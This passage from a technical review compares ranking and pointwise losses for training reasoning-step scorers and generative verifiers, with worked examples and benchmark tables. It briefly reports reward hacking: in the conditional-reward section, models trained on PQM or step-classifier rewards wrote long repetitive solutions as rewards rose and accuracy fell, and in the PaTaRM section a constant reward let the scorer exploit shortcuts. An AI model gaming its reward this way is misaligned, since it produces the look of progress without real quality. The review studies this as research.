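A right step therefore raises the chance by 0.07, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. Repeating the argument along the path gives

later wrong steps < earlier wrong steps ≪ start < earlier right steps < later right steps

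The argument treats all correct steps at the same point as equally good. In practice, a correct step that begins a long detour can lower the chance of success, so the order is more reliable on average than for any single path. Li and Li tested the argument with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal model, using 32 continuations from each step of 256 paths. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they moved in the predicted directions.

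The training loss resembles Plackett–Luce, with a margin m between right and wrong steps. Take path C of the train problem as three steps: it finds 60 km/h, writes the distance as 60 × 4, then answers 260 km. The first two steps are right and the third is wrong. If their raw scores are z(1), z(2) and z(3), and the start has a fixed score of 0, the loss has three terms:

start: −ln(1 / [1 + exp(z(3) + m)])

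step 1: −ln(exp z(1) / [1 + exp z(1) + exp(z(3) + m)])

step 2: −ln(exp z(2) / [1 + exp z(1) + exp z(2) + exp(z(3) + m)])

The loss compares each right step's score with the scores of the start, the earlier right steps and every wrong step, after adding a margin to the wrong steps' scores. Suppose the start is scored 0, two right steps are scored 1 and 2, one wrong step is scored −3, and the margin is 4. The terms for the start and the two right steps are then 1.31, 0.86 and 0.63. Dividing their sum by the number of right steps gives a loss of 1.40.

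Li and Li dropped the order among wrong steps from this version because, in the Math-Shepherd data, every step after the first error is labeled wrong without being checked.

All the scorers started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model and were trained on Math-Shepherd. The table gives best-of-N accuracy, averaged over solutions from three language models and five values of N from 8 to 128. A path's score was its lowest step score.

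| Training | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | 35.8% | 61.5% |
| Squared error, 0 or 1 labels | 36.1% | 62.7% |
| Squared error, tree-search values | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 64.3% |
| PQM, margin 2 | 40.7% | 66.8% |
| PQM, margin 4 | 41.5% | 66.8% |

PQM scores about 2.5 to 3.5 points higher than cross-entropy. The paper's headline result, a rise from 39.8 to 51.4 per cent, is the largest gap in the experiment and occurs where the cross-entropy scorer did worse than the outcome scorer. The third row used different labels, so it doesn't compare losses alone. Squared error does worse than cross-entropy here, but did better in the bidirectional model's loss comparison.

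Most of PQM's advantage depends on the margin. In a separate experiment on slightly less data, average accuracy on MATH500 was 36.2 per cent with no margin, between 41.3 and 41.5 with margins of 2, 4 and 8, and 37.4 with a margin of 16. Without the margin, PQM was no better than cross-entropy. With a margin of 4, restoring the order among wrong steps lowered accuracy from 41.5 to 39.6 per cent.

### What fixes the level between paths?

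In PQM, the fixed start partly links the scores of different paths. If all three scores of path C rise by 1, the loss rises from 1.40 to 1.73, because the wrong step's score moves closer to zero. Without a fixed start, the loss of a step ranking would stay the same.

However, the start fixes only a boundary at zero. When every step of a path is right, raising all the scores always lowers the loss, whether the problem is easy or hard. The loss therefore doesn't determine how far above zero a right step should score.

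The margin also moves the boundary. Suppose a path has one step, which is right half the time, and the scorer can't distinguish the right cases from the wrong ones. With no margin, the terms for the two cases are exactly cross-entropy, and the best score converts to a probability of 0.5. With a margin of 4, the best raw score is −2, which converts to 0.12.

Li and Li's paper shows a similar pattern in a solution whose first error is in the fourth step. PQM's scores convert to 0.42, 0.49 and 0.48 for the three correct steps and 0.004 for the wrong one. The cross-entropy scorer gives the same steps 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.63. PQM makes the error much easier to see, but a cut-off of 0.5 would also reject the correct steps.

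### Comparing candidates after the same beginning

A search often has to choose among several next steps from the same point. *MedCoast* trains its scorer on such choices, using biomedical questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 600 solutions from three language models and merged steps with similar meanings into a tree. Each node, or partial path, gets the label

q = a × (share of correct endings below it) + (1 − a) × proximity

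where proximity is the node's depth divided by the depth of the nearest correct ending below it. It is zero if there is no correct ending. The main results use a = 0, so their labels contain only proximity.

Suppose two nodes at depth 3 share a parent. The nearest correct ending below the first is at depth 4, and the nearest below the second is at depth 6, so their labels are 0.75 and 0.5. The target probability for the pair is σ(0.25), or about 0.562. As with the soft preference targets described earlier, the loss is lowest when the predicted gap equals the true one, here 0.25. But the loss enforces this gap only weakly, since giving both nodes the same score raises the loss by only 0.008 above its minimum.

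The loss still leaves an additive constant undetermined for each group of siblings. A scorer could predict all the gaps between siblings under two parents perfectly and still score one whole group 5 points too high. Such an error can affect MedCoast's search, which averages the scores of nodes from different parts of the tree to decide where to look next. Its best-of-N test also compares finished paths that don't share a parent. The absolute level of the scores may still carry some information, as it did in the chatbot reward models.

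Proximity is also sensitive to luck, because a node with one correct ending among hundreds can get the same label as a node from which every path succeeds. The training procedure favours pairs with close labels, keeping every pair with equal labels but only 43 per cent of pairs with a gap of 1. rStar-Math favoured pairs with larger gaps to avoid noisy comparisons. The soft target reduces the effect of labelling errors, since a small false gap produces a target near one half.

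The researchers compared this loss with direct regression on the labels, using seven biomedical datasets and two language models. They report that regression did slightly worse, but each result came from a single run. Changing the weight a had no statistically significant effect on answers in tests on two language models.

On multiple-choice questions from the datasets used in training, search with the MedCoast scorer had mixed results compared with majority voting under the same limit on generated text. It raised accuracy from 35.9 to 48.3 per cent for Gemma-2-9B but lowered it from 57.3 to 48.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The scorer has 149 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the two medical reward models in the comparison.

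#### Adding the number of steps left

Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, adds a small regression term to a ranking of this kind. The scorer decides which candidate steps are worth sending to a more expensive verifier. Lower scores are better, and the scorer learns from candidates that the verifier has accepted or rejected:

ranking loss = ln(1 + exp[r(accepted) − r(rejected)])

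This is a Bradley–Terry loss with the sign reversed. When an accepted step belongs to a path that reached the right answer, a second loss pulls its score towards a target based on the number of steps left:

regression loss = (r − c × steps left)²

The constant c converts the step count to the scale of the scores. With c = 0.1, an accepted step three steps from the end has a target of 0.3. Rejected steps have no target, so the ranking loss can widen the gap by raising their scores while the accepted step stays at 0.3. The ranking and regression terms can therefore conflict much less than when a Bradley–Terry loss is combined with regression on both steps in a pair.

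The extra term is meant to distinguish between acceptable steps, some of which lead to the answer sooner. But the step count starts from the state before the choice, so two acceptable steps get different targets only if the training data contain a successful path through each and those paths differ in length. If the data contain only one successful path from a state, the term trains the scorer to predict how far away the answer is, but not which step is best.

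The software ranks candidates by this score plus a learned distance between the resulting state and the goal. It also uses the spread of the combined scores to decide how many candidates to verify, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. With a positive sensitivity setting, it verifies more candidates when the scores are widely spread. This conflicts with Qu's explanation that extra checks are most useful when many candidates have close scores.

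On MATH500, with Llama 3.2 1B writing the steps, the full system solved 55.2 per cent of problems with an average of 44.8 verifier calls, while beam search solved 51.8 per cent with 64. The full system therefore used 30 per cent fewer calls, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 44 per cent.

| Parts of the system | Verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every candidate | 64.0 | 45.0% |
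| Filter out invalid steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Filter and rank by distance to the goal | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full system | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The last row adds both the learned scorer and the variable number of checks, so the 3.4-point gain could come from either. No row removes the remaining-steps loss, and its contribution is therefore unknown.

### A chain of probabilities instead of a ranking

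*Conditional reward modelling* seeks comparable scores without any ranking loss. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to predict h(t), the chance that step t is the first to go wrong, given that every earlier step is right. A path has gone wrong, in this sense, when it can no longer lead to the right answer. The chance that the path is still right after t steps is

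S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

Suppose the scorer gives the three steps of path C error chances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40.

| Step | h | Still right after this step, S | First error is here | ln(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.050 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.095 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.513 | 0.342 | −0.51 |

The chance of a first error at step 3 is 0.855 × 0.40, because the first two steps must be correct. The three first-error chances and the path's 0.513 chance of being right add up to 1. The last column gives the rewards for reinforcement learning, which add up to ln 0.513, so the score for the whole path determines the total reward for its steps.

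For a right path, the training loss is −ln S at the last step, which would be 0.67 with these numbers. For a wrong path, it has two parts:

−ln(1 − S) − ln(chance that the first error is at the labelled step)

Path C goes wrong at step 3, so its loss is 0.72 + 1.07 = 1.79.

This is similar to ordinary step scoring. The loss for a right path is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on its steps. The second part of the loss for a wrong path is the same sum, stopping at the first error. The main additions are the term −ln(1 − S) and the rule that multiplies the step scores.

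The extra term distorts the probabilities, because it counts the failure of a wrong path twice. Suppose paths of a certain kind are right with probability p, and the scorer can't tell which ones. The loss is then lowest at

S = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.7, the score S is 0.54. The distortion is the same for every problem, so it doesn't affect comparisons, and a developer could undo it with p = 2S / (1 + S). Without that correction, S is too low to use as a probability in a stopping rule.

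Zhang and colleagues trained this scorer, PQM and an ordinary step classifier on Math-Shepherd, with the same base models. They also pooled solutions to different problems and measured how well each scorer ranked right solutions above wrong ones. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every right solution ranks above every wrong one. The conference version of the paper, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), reports the results.

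| Test | Step classifier | PQM | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, best-of-N | 51.6% | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| GSM-Plus, best-of-N | 67.9% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| MATH500, pooled problems | 0.781 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| GSM-Plus, pooled problems | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| MATH500, beam search | 52.6% | 53.7% | 56.0% |
| MATH500, after reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 72.0% | 77.8% |

The best-of-N figures are averages over two base models and values of N from 8 to 128. The beam-search figures are averages over three language models with 100 samples per problem.

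In best-of-N, the three scorers differ by little more than a point, and PQM's lead over cross-entropy nearly disappears. PQM does worst when solutions to different problems compete, which is expected because its loss only loosely constrains the absolute level of its scores. The step classifier, which has a pointwise loss and no special link between steps, comes close to the conditional scorer on GSM-Plus. Pointwise training therefore seems to be the main reason scores share a common scale across problems.

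The conditional scorer has a clearer advantage in beam search, which selects among partial paths with different beginnings, and its largest advantage is in reinforcement learning. Training with PQM or the step classifier led the language model to write long, repetitive solutions, and rewards rose while accuracy fell. Conditional rewards discourage this because ln(1 − h) is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total reward.

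Training without any answer check scored 77.8 per cent on MATH500, slightly higher than the 76.2 per cent from training on answer checks alone. Results on smaller test sets are less stable. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy was 43.3 per cent with conditional rewards and 33.3 per cent when the researchers added answer checks, a difference of three problems.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many wrong paths had a label for the first error. Without these labels, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 was 38.2 per cent, below the 44.8 per cent for majority voting. Accuracy rose to 47.6 per cent with labels for a tenth of the wrong paths, and to 56.6 per cent with labels for all of them. The chain of probabilities therefore must be trained on where errors occur. Every run included −ln(1 − S), so the experiment doesn't show whether this term helps.

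### Ranking paths with the same chain

*SCPRM* builds on the conditional score but trains it by ranking. It objects to the length penalty from multiplying step scores. A path with a 0.98 chance of being right at each step scores 0.90 after five steps and 0.67 after twenty. If the probabilities are accurate, the lower score is correct, because a longer path has more chances to fail. But small overestimates of risk also accumulate, which matters for questions that require following many links in a knowledge graph.

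SCPRM therefore adds an estimate of how close a path is to its goal:

score = ln[1 − h(1)] + … + ln[1 − h(t)] + ln w

The first part is the *cumulative reward*, which records the risk so far. The second is the *future reward*, in which w measures how well the path matches a plan taken from the question. For the question of which microRNAs are linked to a disease through a gene, the plan is disease → gene → microRNA. A path that has reached a gene matches part of this plan. The reference value for w is between 0 and 1 and comes from the distance between numerical representations of the plan and the path.

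The complete training loss joins order and value:

loss = ranking of whole paths + ranking at the first wrong step + λ × (w − reference value)²

Both ranking terms are Bradley–Terry losses that subtract a margin of 0.3 from the good path's lead. The regression term applies only to w, so training can reduce the ranking losses by changing other parts of the score. If the reference values are 0.8 for a good path and 0.6 for a bad one, these values alone give the good path a lead of 0.29 and a ranking loss of 0.70. If the scorer also gives the bad path's faulty step a risk of 0.9, the lead grows to 2.59 and the loss falls to 0.10, while w stays at its targets.

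The risks have no numerical labels, and the ranking terms only widen the gap between good and bad paths, so 1 − h need not be the true chance that a step is safe. When two finished paths both match the plan, the future reward can't remove the length penalty on the longer one. This reward helps most when a longer partial path is closer to its goal.

The researchers tested the scorers on pairs of paths, one good and one bad, from medical and legal knowledge graphs and from CWQ, a set of general questions that need several links. The table shows how often each scorer put the good path first, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model.

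| Scorer | Medical | Legal | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQM | 81.4% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| Conditional | 91.5% | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary step scorer | 91.8% | 86.7% | 80.2% |
| SCPRM | 95.3% | 88.1% | 81.9% |
| SCPRM without future reward | 89.7% | 80.3% | 71.3% |
| SCPRM without cumulative reward | 84.2% | 78.3% | 70.1% |

SCPRM leads on all three datasets, though its lead on legal questions is smaller than the variation between runs. Its training pairs also resemble the test pairs, which favours it over scorers trained with other losses. PQM again does worst at comparing paths.

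Both parts of the score appear to matter. When the scorer guided a search for answers, removing the future reward lowered the share of legal questions with a correct answer among the top three from 82.3 to 69.7 per cent, and removing the cumulative reward lowered it to 72.6. But each test removes a whole part of the score, including the information it uses, so the results don't show what the regression loss adds. Testing that would mean keeping w in the score and training it by ranking alone.

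The table allows a rough comparison of ranking with pointwise training. Without its future reward, SCPRM uses the same product of probabilities as the conditional scorer but learns it from pairs. It ordered fewer pairs correctly than the conditional scorer, by 1.8 percentage points on medical pairs, 6.7 on legal pairs and 8.3 on CWQ pairs. The two may also differ in other training details, but the result gives no sign that ranking trains this chain better, even on a test that measures only order.

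## Can a model that writes out its judgement learn both?

Most of the scorers discussed so far read a path and output a number directly. A *generative scorer*, such as E-GRM, writes an assessment first. However, E-GRM uses an ordinary numerical scorer to choose among its long judgements.

Regression and ranking losses need a score that changes smoothly with the scorer's parameters. A generative scorer samples its score as text, so the designs below use reinforcement learning instead. The scorer writes several judgements of the same path, and a program reads the number at the end of each and computes a reward. GRPO, the method that E-GRM adapts, then gives each judgement an advantage:

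advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward can be any rule that a program can compute from the scores, so it can measure closeness to a reference score, the order of two paths, or both. The explanatory verifier's reward measures only closeness, PaTaRM's measures only order, and Remedy-R's measures both.

### Rating two solutions together

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to read a problem with two solutions, write out its reasoning, and rate each solution from 0 to 10. They call it an explanatory verifier. As in V1, the model sees a pair, but the reward compares each rating with that solution's own label q, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one:

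s = 0.1 + 0.08 × rating

reward = sum over both solutions of [q ln s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)]

This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The first line keeps s between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. The table shows the reward when one solution is right and the other is wrong.

| Rating of right solution | Rating of wrong solution | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.21 |
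| 9 | 3 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.39 |
| 10 | 10 | −2.41 |
| 0 | 10 | −4.61 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B gave most solutions a 10, whether they were right or wrong.

If a solution has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at s = p. For p = 0.7, the best rating is 7.5, whereas under V1's reward it would be the maximum score. The rating therefore reflects confidence, although dividing it by ten slightly overstates that confidence.

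Garg and colleagues preferred cross-entropy because, they say, squared error often pushes predictions to the extremes. But expected squared error is also lowest at s = p, so any such difference must arise during training. The paper does not compare the two experimentally.

The reward does not compare the two ratings. If the right solution gets a 5 and the wrong one a 6, the reward is only 0.32 lower than with the ratings swapped, even though best-of-N selection would then choose the wrong solution. But a pointwise reward can use pairs in which both solutions are wrong, which a ranking reward would have to skip. The verifier's accuracy on such pairs improved during training.

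Training began with about 3,600 pairs of solutions to 628 mathematics problems. When the researchers added programming problems, the ratings began to cluster around 5. A 5 is the best rating when half the solutions are right and the verifier can't tell which. The researchers doubled the limit on the verifier's text to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed the hardest problems.

#### When to try again

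A system can use the ratings to decide whether to write more solutions, which requires absolute scores and not just a ranking. It starts with two solutions and stops if the verifier judges at least one correct. Otherwise it writes more until the verifier accepts one or the system reaches a limit of k.

Majority voting is weakest in the same situation. On problems that Qwen3-8B failed in all 16 attempts, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, which would count in that answer's favor in a vote.

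On AIME problems, the retry rule was more accurate than voting at low k. At higher k, it was about as accurate and used as little as a third of the tokens. The verifier also worked with solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reaching 77 per cent accuracy on AIME 2025 with three-quarters of the tokens that voting used. The paper doesn't say whether these token counts include the verifier's own text, which could be a large share of the total.

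In another test, a language model read two solutions and the verifier's comments, then wrote a final answer. The baseline was a simple check of whether the two solutions agreed.

| Model writing the final answer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77% → 77% | 67% → 68% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% → 80% | 65% → 71% | 49% → 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% → 76% | 67% → 69% | not tested |

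The largest gain on AIME is worth about two problems, since each year's competition has 30.

Calibration clearly improved. Before training, about half of the model's solutions were right at every rating, while after training the share rose with the rating and stayed fairly close to it. The evidence is a chart, with no expected calibration error to compare with Park and colleagues' results.

These experiments compare the verifier with its untrained version and with voting, but not with a numerical scorer trained on the same solutions or a verifier whose reward includes a ranking term. To save space, the researchers also removed the long thinking that Qwen3 writes before its solution, so the verifier reads only the solution, not the complete reasoning path.

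### Learning single scores from pairs

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) train a generative scorer that reads one answer at a time but learns only from preference pairs. For each answer, it adds its own grading criteria to a fixed set (such as correctness and logic for mathematics), then gives a score out of ten.

During training, the scorer judges each answer in a pair several times. A judgement earns a reward if it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average. The reward is 1.2 if the gap between the score and that average is up to 2 points, and 1.4 if it is larger.

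Suppose the scorer judges paths A and B of the train problem four times each, and the label records only that A is better.

| Path | Scores | Average | Compared with | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7, 4 | 7 | 6 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.2, 0 |
| B | 8, 6, 6, 4 | 6 | 7 | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 |

If A's judgements form one group, their advantages are 0.81, 0.45, 0.45 and −1.71. Training mainly makes the judgement that gave A a 4 less likely. Comparing A's scores with B's average also reduces the effect of chance. For example, A's score of 7 would lose to B's single score of 8, but it beats B's average of 6.

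This reward is a ranking objective, even though the scorer reads one answer at a time, because adding 1 to all eight scores would leave every reward unchanged. The scale gets its meaning from the written criteria, which describe what each range of scores requires, and from an earlier training stage in which the scorer imitated a larger language model's judgements.

During reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter scorer's average score on RewardBench answers fell from 7.77 to 6.66 for preferred answers and from 4.54 to 2.04 for rejected ones. Jian and colleagues point out that the gap between the two averages widened without scores rising indefinitely. But a system with a cut-off of 7 would have accepted the average preferred answer before this training and rejected it after.

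They also trained Bradley–Terry scorers from the same base models on the same data:

| Size and scorer | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 82.0 | 70.3 |
| 8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 87.8 | 78.7 |
| 14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 89.2 | 70.9 |
| 14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 91.5 | 80.3 |

PaTaRM scores lower on RewardBench overall but higher on RewardBench's reasoning category and on RM-Bench. It also chose better answers than the matching Bradley–Terry scorer in 18 of 20 best-of-8 comparisons, all on chat and instruction-following tasks.

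The most relevant test for reasoning paths used PaTaRM as the reward when training language models on mathematics. The table compares PaTaRM with an answer check and with Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a numerical scorer trained on pairs.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.0% | 89.8% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
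| Skywork | 93.6% | 93.7% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| Answer check | 95.0% | 90.6% | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| PaTaRM | 95.2% | 94.3% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

PaTaRM gives the best result in every column, but on MATH-500 it beats the answer check by one problem for the larger model and eight for the smaller one. The test didn't include the matched Bradley–Terry scorers, so PaTaRM's lead over Skywork could come from its base model or training data. Jian and colleagues also didn't test whether PaTaRM can choose the best of several reasoning paths.

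### How much should a larger lead earn?

When Jian and colleagues gave a constant reward of 1.3 for any lead, the 8-billion-parameter scorer's performance collapsed late in training. They think this reward encouraged the scorer to exploit shortcuts, because a tiny lead earned as much as a large one.

A closely related method gave the opposite result. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) also compare each score with the other answer's average, but their reward is 1 if the lead exceeds a margin and −1 otherwise. This worked best of the five rewards they tried. Training collapsed when they used the Bradley–Terry preference probability as the reward, because the scores kept spreading apart.

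The standard deviation in the GRPO formula helps explain the second collapse. Suppose two judgements put the preferred answer ahead by 4 and 5 points. Their preference probabilities are almost equal, at 0.982 and 0.993, but dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of −1 and 1. Leads of −1 and 1 would give the same advantages. Training therefore pushes just as hard for an unnecessary extra point as to correct a wrong order.

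PaTaRM's graded reward avoids this because it stops rising at a lead of 2 points. Once every judgement gives a lead larger than that, all the rewards are equal and training stops widening the lead, much as it does with a hinge loss. This cap doesn't explain why a constant reward failed in one project and worked in the other. Both projects trained Qwen3-8B, but on different preference data, and only PaTaRM's scorer had first learned to imitate a larger model's judgements.

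Song and colleagues also used the strength of each preference. They required the preferred answer to score more than 1 point higher if annotators found it "much better", and higher by any amount if they found it "better". With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score from 72.9 to 74.0 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that includes mathematics and code.

Their comparison of objectives is more informative for choosing between numerical and generative scorers, because all four scorers used the same 32-billion-parameter base model and the same 21,000 preference pairs.

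| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Numerical, Bradley–Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Generative, one answer at a time (IRPM) | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Generative, two answers together | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

Both generative scorers clearly beat both numerical ones. The data contain preferences rather than ratings of single answers, which puts squared error at a disadvantage. Both benchmarks also measure only how well a scorer orders answers.

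Writing an assessment accounts for part of the gain. When the 8-billion-parameter version gave only a score, its average fell from 74.0 to 71.6.

### Order first, then closeness

*Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) combines the regression and ranking objectives in one reward, though its scorer judges translations rather than reasoning paths. In training, the scorer reads a source sentence and two translations, writes an analysis of their accuracy, fluency and completeness, and scores each translation from 0 to 100. The reference scores come from professional translators' assessments.

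The closeness term uses a version of the Huber loss. For an error e, in points,

penalty = e² / 10 if |e| ≤ 5, and |e| − 2.5 otherwise

Let ψ be the average penalty for the two translations, divided by 5. The reward is

reward = (1 if the order is right, 0 otherwise) × (1 − βψ)

where β sets the importance of closeness. Exact scores earn the maximum reward of 1 for any β, so the two objectives have the same best answer. Suppose the reference scores are 80 and 60, and β is 0.1.

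| Predicted scores | Order | ψ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 60 | Right | 0 | 1 |
| 84 and 70 | Right | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 and 99 | Right | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| 69 and 71 | Wrong | 1.7 | 0 |

A ranking reward alone would give the first three rows the same reward.

Because the terms are multiplied, closeness counts only when the order is right, which is harsh on pairs with close reference scores. If the reference scores are 81 and 80, predictions of 80 and 81 get 0, while predictions of 100 and 99 get 0.67. E-GRM's hinge loss ignores such pairs, whereas Remedy-R leaves out only exact ties.

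The formula can also give a wrong order a higher reward than a correct one if β is too large. Tan and colleagues say ψ lies roughly between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 when both errors are above 7.5 points. With β = 0.5, errors above 12.5 points on both translations would make the reward for a correct order negative, while a wrong order would get zero.

To test the closeness term, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version with and without it. They used data from WMT22, a 2022 evaluation of automatic translation metrics.

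| Reward | Agreement on translation systems | Agreement on single translations |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | 87.6% | 52.7% |
| Order and closeness | 89.1% | 54.8% |

Adding a pointwise term improved the ranking, raising the scorer's agreement with human comparisons by 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that the term made the scores less coarse, since the measure for single translations favours scorers that use many different values. The researchers didn't train a version on closeness alone or report how close the scores came to the human ones.

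For reasoning paths, the nearest equivalent of the translators' scores would be a teacher model's ratings or Monte Carlo value estimates. Neither has been tried with this reward. Monte Carlo estimates would be difficult to use because the reward treats any difference between two estimates as a real difference in quality. With eight continuations per step, two equally good steps usually get different estimates, so the scorer would have to guess which was higher and would get no reward for half of its guesses.

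### What the writing costs

A numerical scorer only reads a path once, while a generative scorer also has to write its judgement one token at a time. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a system could spend the computation used for writing judgements on generating more candidate solutions instead.

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A generative scorer with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 32 trillion operations to read a path of 1,000 tokens and write a judgement of the same length. A numerical scorer of the same size only reads the path, so it needs about 16 trillion, and it is faster still because it can read all the tokens in parallel. Li and Zhu's 2-million-parameter scorer, which reuses hidden states that the language model has already computed, would need about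 80 million operations for a path with 20 steps, or 400,000 times fewer than the generative scorer.

The difference is smaller when scoring is only part of the work. In Jian and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a training step took 25 per cent longer with the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM (1,230 seconds) than with a Bradley–Terry scorer of the same size (987 seconds). At 14 billion parameters, it took 39 per cent longer.

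Judging answers in pairs takes more computation than judging each one separately, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Sixteen paths need 16 separate judgements but form 120 pairs. In Song and colleagues' experiments, scoring took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 seconds with RM-R1, which compares pairs. A Bradley–Terry scorer was faster than either.

Comparisons also have to be turned into scores before they can serve as rewards. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a numerical scorer and a pairwise generative one on the same preferences. The generative scorer ranked answers much better, but lost most of this advantage when its probability of preferring an answer was used as the reward. Rewarding each answer for the number of others it beat worked better, raising the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8 to 41.3 per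 cent. But this reward keeps only the order, so paths A, B, C and D would get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, although B and C are much closer in quality than C and D.

Generative scorers can also improve their scores with extra computation. IRPM gave two answers the same score in 8.2 per cent of comparisons, which is a problem for best-of-N selection. Averaging eight judgements of each answer reduced ties to 0.47 per cent and raised the 32-billion-parameter version's average over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4, but took eight times as much computation.

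A model that writes several judgements can still score lower than a good numerical scorer. On the 2023 translation data, Remedy-R with 14 billion parameters averaged 73.0 after one judgement and 74.9 after six. ReMedy, an earlier Bradley–Terry scorer with 9 billion parameters, reached 76.2 in a single pass. The two have different base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing a judgement. For reasoning paths, the papers on the explanatory verifier, PaTaRM and Remedy-R don't compare their scorers with a small numerical one that has the same amount of computation to spend on extra paths.
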